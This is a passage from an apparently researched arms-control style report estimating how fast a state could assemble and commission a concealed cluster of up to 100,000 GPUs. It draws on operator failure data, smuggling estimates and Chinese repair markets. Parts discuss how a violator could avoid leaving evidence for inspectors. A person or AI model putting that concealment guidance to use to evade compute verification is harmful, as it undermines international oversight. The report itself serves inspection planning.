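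The difficulty therefore depends mostly on whether the stored hardware fits the prepared site. Air-cooled servers can be installed a few to a rack in an older data center, if the building has enough total power and cooling. A GB300 rack can't be divided this way. A state that stored these racks but prepared a hall for air-cooled servers would have to install distribution units, coolant pipes and much heavier power connections. Assembly could then take closer to the four to eight months needed for a converted site than the two or three months needed for a prepared one.

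## How long does it take to get from power-on to stable training?

A cluster with power, cooling and network cables can't train a large model until its operators have found and fixed the faulty parts. For 100,000 H100s, this probably takes an experienced builder two to four weeks after the last rack is in place, and an inexperienced team one to three months. Both figures are estimates, because operators publish defect rates and test times but rarely the dates of the whole process.

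The chips in a training run work in step, so one bad part can slow or stop them all, and a large cluster has many parts. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs at Google, where a single machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. The most detailed public account of commissioning is *From bare metal to a 70B model*, which explains how Imbue, a small AI company, brought up a cluster of 4,088 H100s with over 12,000 connections.

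### Testing in stages

Operators test the smallest units first, since a fault is much harder to locate once thousands of machines are working together. They begin by installing the operating system and compatible firmware and drivers on every server. About 10% of Imbue's 511 servers failed to boot, mostly because of physical faults such as unconnected cables, broken power supplies and missing internal wires. Later, upgrading firmware on only half the cluster could disrupt the software that manages the network, which Imbue then had to restart on every switch.

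Next, each server runs a heavy workload alone. At Imbue, GPU faults usually appeared within a couple of hours. Technicians fixed most of them by sliding the 200-pound server out of its rack, unplugging its cables, and removing and reinserting its GPUs. About a quarter of the servers also needed their internal cables reseated. Reflection trained a model on 6,144 GB300s, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 2 to 2.5 hours for the test that every new or repaired server must pass. Google's tests take many hours, according to Wen and colleagues, and a server that fails is repaired and retested until it passes.

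The next step is to get the links between servers working. Imbue's management software couldn't detect the cluster's 320 switches because a design mistake had divided the network into eight unconnected parts. After workers rewired it, the switches overheated because gaps between them let hot air flow back to the front. Many ports then failed as soon as they carried traffic, and at one point about 10% of the network had problems. Imbue pushed as much data as possible through every port at once, kept the ports that still worked and disabled the rest for later repair.

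Servers that work individually can still fail when they run a job together. Imbue's test for stalls between servers could take 12 to 24 hours to reveal a problem. When a job on 48 servers failed for no clear reason, Imbue ran smaller jobs on six groups of eight, and then on eight new groups of six. Usually one job failed in each round, and the faulty server was the one that the two failing groups had in common. Slow servers are harder to detect. *Guard* (2026) warns that standard stress and communication tests miss "grey nodes", which keep working but fall behind in long training runs.

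Storage needs its own test because the cluster regularly saves checkpoints, which let a run resume after a failure. Reflection's pretraining checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes each. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a cluster of 504 B200s, describes a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. On the same cluster, startup once took more than eight hours because of a problem loading the training data.

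The last stage before full scale is a trial run. Reflection ran its final software on part of the cluster and compared training error, time per step and memory use with what it expected. A good trial doesn't guarantee that the full cluster will perform as well. According to Lablup, training speed on the B200 cluster fell by 22% when the run grew from 16 servers to 60, and engineers had to change how the software divided the work.

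### How long the tests and repairs take

If nothing failed, the tests would take less than a week, because thousands of servers can run them at the same time. Repairs take much longer. At Imbue's defect rates, up to 4,375 of the 12,500 servers in a 100,000-GPU cluster would fail to boot or need their cables reseated, and 30,000 of the 300,000 links would need attention. If two people need two hours per server and one person needs 15 minutes per link, the repairs would take 25,000 hours of work, or 25 days for 100 people working ten hours a day. Under the same assumptions, repairs would take 25 people about ten days for 10,000 GPUs, and ten people two or three days for 1,000.

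The defect rates are Imbue's own figures from one cluster, and the repair times are assumptions. Much of the work can overlap with installation, as it must have at Colossus, where training began on part of the cluster 19 days after the first rack arrived. Two to four weeks after the last rack therefore seems enough for an experienced builder.

Less experienced teams have taken longer. Imbue had help from Dell, NVIDIA and its data-center partners, but for the first few months its runs often failed without anyone knowing which server was at fault. CoreWeave, a cloud company, began building one of the first H100 clusters in January and used about 3,500 of its GPUs for a benchmark in June. Those five months include construction, so they overstate the time for commissioning. But the benchmark lasted only 11 minutes, so it didn't show that the cluster could train for weeks.

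### How often a working cluster stops

"Stable" training still involves frequent interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a model it trained on 16,384 H100s, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. GPU problems of all kinds caused 58.7% of them, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) lists the two main types as failures of the GPU itself or its fast links (30.1%) and failures of its memory (17.2%).

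These 419 interruptions are one every 3.1 hours. If each chip fails independently and at the same average rate, a cluster with twice as many chips will fail twice as often:

**time between interruptions = average time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips**

At Llama 3's rate, one GPU and its share of the other equipment would cause an interruption about once in six years, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate for the network alone. If each link between a GPU server and a switch lasts five years on average, the first failure among 100,000 GPUs is likely within half an hour.

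Other clusters provide a check on this rule. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Cluster | Measured time between interruptions | Calculated for 100,000 GPUs at the same rate |
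|---|---|---|
| 504 B200s (Lablup) | 78 hours | 23 minutes |
| 1,024 GPUs (*TrainMover*) | 7.9 hours | 5 minutes |
| 6,144 GB300s (Reflection) | 4.7 hours | 17 minutes |
| 16,384 H100s (Llama 3) | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| About 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |

The last row assumes eight GPUs per server, and Lablup counted failures, including slowdowns, rather than interruptions. The data from four of the five clusters imply 17 to 50 minutes, so half an hour is a reasonable central figure. Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, but they describe this as both an estimate and production data. That figure is much worse than their own 32,000-GPU job would suggest.

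Failures are not fully independent. Several power faults disabled Reflection's entire fleet at once. A few bad machines also cause a large share of the problems. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Finding and removing such machines can therefore lower the failure rate. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) claims that the daily failure rate on a cluster of thousands of GPUs fell from 2% to 0.1% after operators targeted recurring faults.

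### Reducing the loss

Each failure sets training back by the restart time plus the time since the last checkpoint, which is half the checkpoint interval on average. If a restart takes 10 minutes and the cluster saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes, each failure sets training back by 15 minutes. These delays take up about 8% of the time at Llama 3's scale, but half of it if failures come every 30 minutes.

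Failures can waste more time than this. Reflection's run had 103 recoveries in about 20 days, and the median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes. The cluster then typically needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed, and 19 times it crashed again before it had fully recovered. Over the full 21.9 days, including 1.7 days the cluster spent on other work, only 77% of the time went into progress that Reflection kept. Fixes made before the last fifth of the run raised that share from 73% to 92%, so a team can improve a great deal within weeks.

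Spare servers shorten restarts because the operator doesn't have to wait for a repair. Imbue preferred to have 10 to 20% more machines than a run needed. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for its main job and ran less important work on the other eight until the main job needed them.

At 100,000 GPUs, checkpoints and spares are no longer enough. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. They solve this by dividing the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so a GPU failure stops only its own group. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), which describes the same approach, puts the size of a replacement group at about 4,000 GPUs. Once the group is ready, it copies the current state of the model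 and rejoins the run.

This method reduced the delay per failure to about 3 minutes and should raise effective training time to 80%. Meta measured the delay on 98,000 GPUs, but tested the method's effect on model quality with only 256. A violator without such software could still train, but the run would take almost twice as long.

Software can work around a broken server, but someone still has to repair it. Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3% of new machines break every week. In a cluster of 12,500 servers, that would be 375 a week, or about 54 a day. At four hours of labor each, the repairs would keep about 20 people busy. Scaling the rate from Meta's 32,000-GPU job to the same number of servers gives about 29 interruptions a day. Teague and colleagues expect hands-on work, such as reseating transceivers and cleaning fiber connectors, to be the main obstacle under water. It is manageable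 on land, but a concealed cluster would need a repair crew on site for as long as it ran.

### What changes with a concealed stock

All of these measurements come from companies that operated openly, so applying them to concealed chips is an inference. The most useful measurements concern mixed hardware, old faults, spares and staff.

A stock collected over several years may contain several generations of chips. Each generation needs its own tests, and in a training run that mixes them, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at every step. When Reflection moved between hardware generations, it found that a widely used piece of software gave incorrect results on the new chips with the model design it was then using. Engineers also need time to learn how to repair new hardware. Six months into Google's work on one new type of machine, engineers had seen only half as many kinds of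 failure as on earlier types, according to Wen and colleagues. A violator could avoid most of these problems by using one generation per cluster, if it had enough chips of that generation.

The chips' history could shorten or lengthen the time to stable training. Chips that have already run for a year are past their first weeks, when faults are common. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) attributes some of its hardware failures to the cluster being brand new. But if previous owners got rid of their least reliable machines, a concealed stock could contain an unusual number of them. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that the heavy load of training can expose defects that factory tests would miss. Some of these defects cause wrong results without any error message. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours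 and several days.

If concealed GPUs failed at the same rate per GPU as those in the table's 1,024-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure every 5 minutes. If it needed 10 minutes to restart, it would make almost no progress. The violator would first have to find and remove bad servers, use fault-tolerant software or train on fewer GPUs.

The effect of having few spares would be easier to predict. A violator with exactly 100,000 GPUs who set aside as many spares as Imbue recommends would have about 83,000 to 91,000 left for the run. The violator could use parts from broken machines to repair others, but the supply would shrink over time.

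The shortage of experienced engineers probably matters most. Reflection had two people on call around the clock, and much of its speed came from software it had developed in earlier runs to detect failures and restart training automatically. Lablup reports a median downtime of 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours with manual ones, though the first figure is based on only 12 series of restarts. A state whose AI companies already run large clusters would have such engineers and software, and a cautious inspector should assume it would use them on the project. The estimate of one to three months applies to a state that lacks them or can't trust the engineers with the secret.

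### Training before the cluster is complete

A violator can start training before every server has passed its tests. Imbue ran training jobs on 100 to 200 servers while much of its network was still unreliable. Reflection changed the number of GPUs in its training run several times during a later stage without losing progress, and Meta's method lets new groups of GPUs join a run that has already started.

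Training during assembly can save substantial time. At Colossus, about 25,000 GPUs seem to have been running from day 19 to day 39 after the first rack arrived. If all of them were training, and the number then rose steadily to 100,000 on day 61, the GPUs did as much work in those six weeks as the full cluster could do in 19 days. An inspector who added the whole assembly time to the whole training time would then overestimate the breakout time by 19 days.

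## What do smuggled chips in China show about running clusters without the manufacturer?

A violator could not get help from NVIDIA when a stored server failed. Chinese companies using smuggled chips have had the same problem since September 2022, when the United States banned exports of the A100 and H100 to China. They are the closest real example of running covertly acquired hardware without official support. Their experience is strong evidence that the chips can keep working, but it is only weak evidence of how fast anyone could assemble 100,000 of them.

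### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. For each of two smuggling routes, they took factors such as the number of sellers and the chips each one sold per year from news reports. They also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though some listings were probably fake.

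In 2026, Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It also adjusts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and arrives at a median of 530,000. The second estimate, like Grunewald and Fist's, multiplies the number of sellers by how much each sells, and its median is 700,000.

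| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, both methods combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring because they share some inputs. ChinaTalk's analyst started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used their range for the number of sellers that year.

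Two unproven cases also account for almost 90% of the alleged total in Epoch AI's first estimate. In one, American prosecutors accuse three people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of these servers in China, although Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half went there. The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported about 50,000 more GPUs than NVIDIA later found at its sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

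Few people still dispute that smuggling happens on a significant scale. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied it for years, but in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### Whole servers, in small lots

The court cases mostly concern complete servers. In September 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of a California computer company with sending servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore. One of his orders, worth about $7.6 million, was for 27 H100 servers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At eight GPUs per server, that is 216 chips.

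Other known lots range from a few hundred chips to a few thousand. Epoch AI cites one seller who said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another who described a single order of 2,000. Grunewald and Fist describe an order of about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, that spent some weeks in a Malaysian data center before going to China. They report that buyers in 2024 typically waited weeks rather than months for delivery. Some chips probably arrive as parts, because Chinese retailers also sell servers that Chinese manufacturers built around banned NVIDIA chips.

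Larger systems have now reached China too. A Bloomberg investigation, published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, found an NVIDIA GB300 rack at a Shanghai data center, where a company had offered it as collateral for a loan. Jensen Huang had once claimed that this rack was too big to smuggle. A second company had listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site. If the H200 servers hold eight GPUs each, this equipment totals only about 330 GPUs, but the site may contain many more because the documents cover only collateral.

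A stock of 100,000 chips would take about 40 orders of 2,400, or more than 450 orders the size of the California one. The time spent collecting them would not count towards assembly time, but the resulting stock would probably mix server models and chip generations, which slows commissioning.

### Repairs, spares and software

NVIDIA usually replaces GPUs that fail under warranty, but it can't legally do so for banned products in China, so independent workshops repair them. Reuters found about a dozen of these workshops in July 2025, as reported in *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). One firm in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, charging 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each, and has a test room for up to 256 servers, set up like its customers' data centers. Another can repair up to 200 a month, at about 10% of the chip's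 original price. The work includes testing software, fixing fans, circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. The article doesn't give turnaround times or the source of the spare parts.

People in the trade told Reuters that some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years and were failing more often, and that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If repairs are spread evenly over time, 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,700 to 4,200 repairs a month. A dozen workshops could handle 4,200 a month if they averaged as many repairs as the two in Shenzhen, but that average is probably optimistic because the firms that talked to reporters may be larger than most. A single cluster of this size could therefore occupy much of the repair trade as it existed in 2025.

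A violator planning only one training run would need far fewer repairs. At the same rate, 5 to 13% of its GPUs would need repair during a three-month run, so the spare machines Imbue recommends (10 to 20%) would roughly cover the loss. Repair capacity matters more to a state that wants to keep a cluster running for years.

An NVIDIA spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". NVIDIA has a clear interest in saying this, because it wants to discourage smuggling and reassure the government that export controls work. The repair trade is good evidence against the claim, since customers would be unlikely to pay thousands of dollars to fix a chip that was useless without NVIDIA's support.

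Software has been a smaller obstacle than repairs. Anyone can download NVIDIA's drivers and its NCCL software, though firmware for complete systems can be harder to get without a support contract. Software could become a bigger obstacle with newer chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA was developing a feature to track the location of Blackwell and later chips.

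### DeepSeek and clusters of thousands

The best-known cluster that may contain a large number of smuggled chips is that of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In December 2025 the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop a new model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centers in countries where NVIDIA could sell them, and after an inspection, workers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. The smugglers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, which The Decoder describes as easier to transport and maintain. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) puts the number of chips at 2,000 to 2,300.

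A senior American official similarly told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, and that the chips were probably in its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew this, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

NVIDIA called the December report "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence for it. According to PhoneArena, a weak source, DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training the model on NVIDIA's H800 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about the official's claim.

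Unemployment Labs then published technical evidence in November 2026, in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Developers begin training by filling a model with random numbers, and the pattern of these numbers can depend on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of the pattern survive in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs searched published models for patterns that match particular chips and found Blackwell patterns in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

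This makes it hard to believe that DeepSeek had no access to Blackwells. But the pattern identifies only the chips on which a model's training started, so it is indirect evidence about the rest of the training. It also doesn't show where the chips were or how the company got them. The American government claims that Moonshot, for example, both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

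The smaller of DeepSeek's two new models, V4-Flash, matches the B200 or B300, which fits the account of smuggled eight-chip servers. The larger one, V4-Pro, matches the GB200 or GB300, the chips in NVIDIA's large racks. DeepSeek either obtained some of these racks too or started V4-Pro on someone else's. The evidence that Chinese operators can run rack-scale systems without NVIDIA is therefore weaker than the evidence that they can run ordinary servers without it.

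Even if all these models were trained on smuggled chips inside China, the clusters were small by frontier standards. Unemployment Labs estimates that each run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for up to three months. At about 2.5 H100s per Blackwell, the largest cluster would equal about 7,500 H100s, less than a tenth of the 100,000-H100 cluster.

None of these accounts gives the date when a cluster's chips arrived or when it began training, so assembly time is unknown, and the available dates limit it only loosely. According to Epoch AI, the Super Micro indictment describes diversions of B200s from April 2025, and DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. If DeepSeek's chips entered China no earlier than April 2025, it took at most a year to buy, ship and install them and to train and release the models. Training V4-Flash probably took six to eight weeks. The remaining ten months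 or so could include long waits for shipments, so assembly could have taken two weeks or six months.

### High-Flyer's legal cluster

DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a large cluster before the export ban. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer had about 1,000 GPUs in 2019 and more than 10,000 A100s by the middle of 2022. It had also spent about $180 million on two data centers. Only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had that many chips. The A100 had been on sale for only about two years, so High-Flyer must have bought and installed them within that time. By Epoch AI's conversion, 10,000 A100s equal about 3,200 H100s.

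CSIS attributes part of DeepSeek's success to its background in trading, because trading firms compete on the speed of their computers and networks. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that NVIDIA could sell in China until October 2023. The run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on that many chips. Many of DeepSeek's technical improvements compensate for slow links, which CSIS considers good evidence that it really used H800s. A violator with a makeshift network would need engineers with the same skills.

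SemiAnalysis has claimed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer own about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, including at least 10,000 H100s, which have never been legal to export to China. The claim relies on anonymous sources, and a company-wide total doesn't show whether the H100s ever worked as one cluster.

High-Flyer's record supports using the shorter commissioning estimate, two to four weeks for 100,000 H100s, for a state that can recruit engineers with similar experience. It does not prove that they could meet that estimate on their first attempt, because engineers who have run only 10,000 chips may not have the fault-tolerant software that a cluster ten times as large needs.

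### Hiding from the exporter

Chinese operators have mainly had to hide their chips from American authorities and from NVIDIA and its partners. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group in the Super Micro case allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. Inside China, buying, selling and repairing the chips is legal, and public tenders show that the government and military have bought some. One Shenzhen workshop advertises its test room on social media. The Straits Times reports that a company at the Shanghai site openly recruited engineers to work on H100s and H200s, and that lenders with government ties accepted restricted hardware as collateral.

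Some people working with smuggled chips in China had reason to avoid the attention of Chinese authorities too. Repairers asked Reuters not to name them because they feared scrutiny from both Chinese and American authorities, and Ferreira reports that Moonshot evaded both Chinese import controls and American export controls. But evading import controls is much easier than hiding a running cluster from inspectors who are looking for one.

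Under an agreement, the workshop's advertisement, the job postings and the loan documents could all lead inspectors to undeclared chips. A government could avoid leaving this evidence by employing its own repairers and engineers and paying for the hardware itself. But it would then lose access to the open market in parts and skills that has kept smuggled chips running in China, and would need other sources of both before assembling a cluster.

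## At what cluster size does each requirement set the pace?

The type of site usually matters more than the size of the cluster. At a prepared site, installing the servers takes longest at every size from 1,000 to 100,000 H100s. At a converted site, power and cooling take longest, and at a new site, the building and its power supply take longest. The main exception is a violator without optical transceivers, who might wait longer for them than for anything except a new site.

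### How the delays combine

Crews can work on power, cooling, the network and racking (moving, mounting and connecting the servers) at the same time, so together these take as long as the slowest of them. Commissioning the full cluster has to wait until all four are finished:

**assembly time = max(power, cooling, network, racking) + commissioning**

Project planners call the slowest chain of tasks the critical path, because any delay on it delays the whole project. Tasks off that path can run slightly late without changing the finish date.

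For a cluster of 100,000 H100s in a converted factory, with every part already in storage, power and cooling take four to eight months, racking two to three, and cabling about two. Doubling the number of people who mount servers would save no time, because the servers still could not run until the power was ready. Commissioning then adds two weeks to three months, for a total of 4.5 to 11 months.

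At a new site, the cooling and racks need a building first, so the formula counts construction time as part of theirs. The formula can overestimate the total time because it ignores staged work, such as xAI's early training on part of Colossus, or underestimate it if the same electricians have to work on both power and cooling.

### Estimates for nine cases

The totals below are this report's own estimates. They assume H100s in eight-GPU servers and a violator with every part in storage. The low estimates are for an experienced team working at about the fastest plausible pace. The high estimates are for a slower team that has never commissioned a large cluster. Times are in months, so 0.25 is about a week.

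| H100s | Site | Slowest parallel task | Commissioning | Assembly time | Limiting requirement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Prepared | 0.25–0.5 | 0.25–1 | 0.5–1.5 | Racking | Labor estimate |
| 1,000 | Converted | 1–2 | 0.25–1 | 1.25–3 | Power and cooling | Quantity of equipment |
| 1,000 | New | 3–9 | 0.25–1 | 3.25–10 | Building and power | Meta's tents, a builder's claim |
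| 10,000 | Prepared | 0.5–1 | 0.5–2 | 1–3 | Racking | Labor estimate, Imbue's cluster |
| 10,000 | Converted | 2–4 | 0.5–2 | 2.5–6 | Power and cooling | Quantity of equipment |
| 10,000 | New | 4–20 | 0.5–2 | 4.5–22 | Building and power | Meta's tents, Huawei's campus |
| 100,000 | Prepared | 2–3 | 0.5–3 | 2.5–6 | Racking | Colossus 1 and 2, Abilene |
| 100,000 | Converted | 4–8 | 0.5–3 | 4.5–11 | Power, then cooling | Colossus 1 and 2 |
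| 100,000 | New | 11.5–33 | 0.5–3 | 12–36 | Power | Five commercial sites |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s at a prepared site takes about as long to get working as a cluster of 10,000 at a converted site, so having the building ready saves about as much time as using a tenth as many chips.

The racking times for the two smaller sizes assume that a crew of four installs nine servers a day. At that rate, one or two crews need one to two weeks for 1,000 H100s, and five to ten crews need two to four weeks for 10,000. Less is known about how long an inexperienced team would take to commission clusters of these sizes, so the upper limits of one and two months for commissioning are judgments.

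New evidence supports the three months at the largest prepared site. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, claims in its *S-1/A* stock-market filing that the first cluster at Colossus 2 came online in 91 days. The whole project took almost eight months, but the claim makes sense as a measure of installation, because 91 days before Epoch AI's date for that cluster is July 20, 2025, about when the first racks were in place.

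The estimates for new sites are the least certain. In 2025, Meta put some of its GPUs in industrial tents while it was still constructing the permanent buildings. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by the satellite-monitoring company SynMax, ranks the project as the fastest of 138 in America, with the first structures standing 56 days after land clearing began. Adding two months for a tent to the low estimates for power and cooling at a converted site gives three months for 1,000 H100s and four for 10,000.

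These low estimates may be too optimistic for small sites. Where's Your Ed At's *Where Are All The Data Centers*, by a critic of the AI boom, uses a one-megawatt facility in North Carolina to argue that even the simplest data center is difficult to build. Eusterman (2026), in *How Giga builds AI-ready data centers in 9 months*, says nine months is less than half the usual time. He is promoting a builder's services, so this is weak evidence, but nine months seems a reasonable high estimate for a site under two megawatts. For 10,000 H100s, the high estimate is the 20 months that Huawei took in Inner Mongolia, although its first building there had three times the power of a cluster that size.

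For 100,000 H100s at a new site, the fastest recorded times for each step (putting up a tent, then installing power and cooling at the pace of Colossus 1, then two weeks of commissioning) add up to less than seven months. No one is known to have built a new site of this size that quickly. The fastest commercial sites took 16 months to first operation, so the low estimate of 12 months is a judgment between those two figures. SpaceX's industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt site is about two years, near the middle of the range. Some sites take longer than the high estimate. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that some of the largest take about 3.6 years.

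The large projects SynMax followed finished about as quickly as the smaller ones. If so, a new site for 100,000 H100s shouldn't take much longer than one for 10,000, contrary to the table. This is plausible for construction, but the 138 projects averaged 65 megawatts and 94% of them were part of very large campuses, so they are weak evidence about sites of 2 or even 20 megawatts. SynMax also excludes extreme delays from its median. Of nearly 600 projects developers had announced for 2026, it expected only about 200 to come online that year.

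### Where the requirements change

A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about 1.4 megawatts, or 1.75 with cooling. Ordinary commercial power and a large air-cooled chiller are enough. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, manufacturers' standard designs for one megawatt use these chillers, as do hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. The network needs only two tiers, with 24 switches and 2,000 links. Because no single requirement is hard to meet, racking and commissioning take up a large part of the total time, even at a converted site.

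Several requirements change near 10,000 H100s, which draw 14 megawatts before cooling. A site of this size needs an industrial power supply, usually with its own lines from a substation. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants become economical at 5 to 10 megawatts. That threshold is based on cost, so a violator in a hurry could instead cool the cluster with nine air-cooled chillers.

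A network of 128-port switches also needs a third tier above 8,192 GPUs if every GPU must be able to send at full speed. Going from 8,192 to 10,000 GPUs then doubles the number of switches, from 192 to about 390. But a violator can avoid the third tier by accepting a slower network. If each leaf switch serves 80 GPUs and has 48 links to the spine, two tiers can connect 10,240 GPUs with only 176 switches. Traffic through the spine would have 60% of full bandwidth, which should slow training only slightly. The third tier is therefore unlikely to set the pace.

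Another change comes at about 24,000 H100s, when the cluster uses all the power in an ordinary large data-center building. In late 2023, Meta designed two clusters of this size, each to use all the power in one building, typically the low tens of megawatts (Meta 2025). At 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, 24,000 GPUs need about 34 megawatts. Meta made room by removing every server that wasn't for AI, according to ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training*. A larger cluster needs several such buildings or one with an unusually large power supply.

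For a cluster of about 100,000 H100s, the electrical supply takes the longest to set up unless it already exists. The computing equipment draws about 140 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%, so the whole site needs 168 to 210 megawatts.

Many factories have far less power than that, but some cryptocurrency mines have enough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and some sites have up to 500 megawatts. A violator who took over one of the larger mines would already have the power supply, which takes the longest to obtain, so the pace would depend on cooling and on electrical work inside the building.

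### If the transceivers are missing

The table assumes that the network parts are in storage. If the violator has to buy transceivers on the open market, the wait of 6 to 15 months replaces any shorter task in the formula.

| 100,000 H100s | All parts in storage | Transceivers missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared site | 2.5–6 months | 6.5–18 months |
| Converted site | 4.5–11 months | 6.5–18 months |
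| New site | 12–36 months | 12–36 months |

A shortage of transceivers removes the prepared site's whole advantage over the converted one, because neither cluster can be finished until the transceivers arrive. The shortage makes no difference at a new site, where the transceivers arrive before the building is ready. Evidence that a state lacks transceivers is therefore most useful to an inspector when the state seems to have a prepared site.

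Small clusters depend less on transceivers. At the density of Colossus, 1,000 H100s fill 16 racks, which fit in two facing rows about five meters long. Active copper cables, which contain chips that strengthen the signal, reach just under five meters according to Hot Chips. They could make many of the links, and the violator could probably take the 1,000 or so transceivers still needed from an ordinary data center.

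### If the chips are rack-scale systems

GB300 racks with the computing speed of 100,000 H100s would take 5 to 10 weeks to install at a site built for them. Installation and commissioning together would take about 2 to 5.5 months, slightly less than for H100 servers. Backplane faults like those in the first GB200 racks could lengthen commissioning enough to eliminate that difference.

Meta's older data centers have no liquid cooling, but Meta found a quicker way to run Blackwell GPUs in them than installing water pipes and pumps. It surrounded each pair of racks holding 72 GPUs with four racks of equipment that transfers heat from the GPUs' liquid coolant to the air of the hall. The six racks together draw about 140 kilowatts, or 23 per rack. Meta's earlier H100 racks held two servers each (Lockwood, *Meta's H100 clusters*) and would have drawn about 20 kilowatts. An air-cooled hall that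 can handle H100 racks can therefore handle these groups with only slightly wider spacing.

This method also needs less floor space than H100s at Meta's density. The equivalent of 100,000 H100s would take up about 3,300 rack positions, compared with 6,250. But a violator would need more than 2,200 of the cooling racks and would have to build or buy any it hadn't stored.

### If the chips are in several nearby buildings

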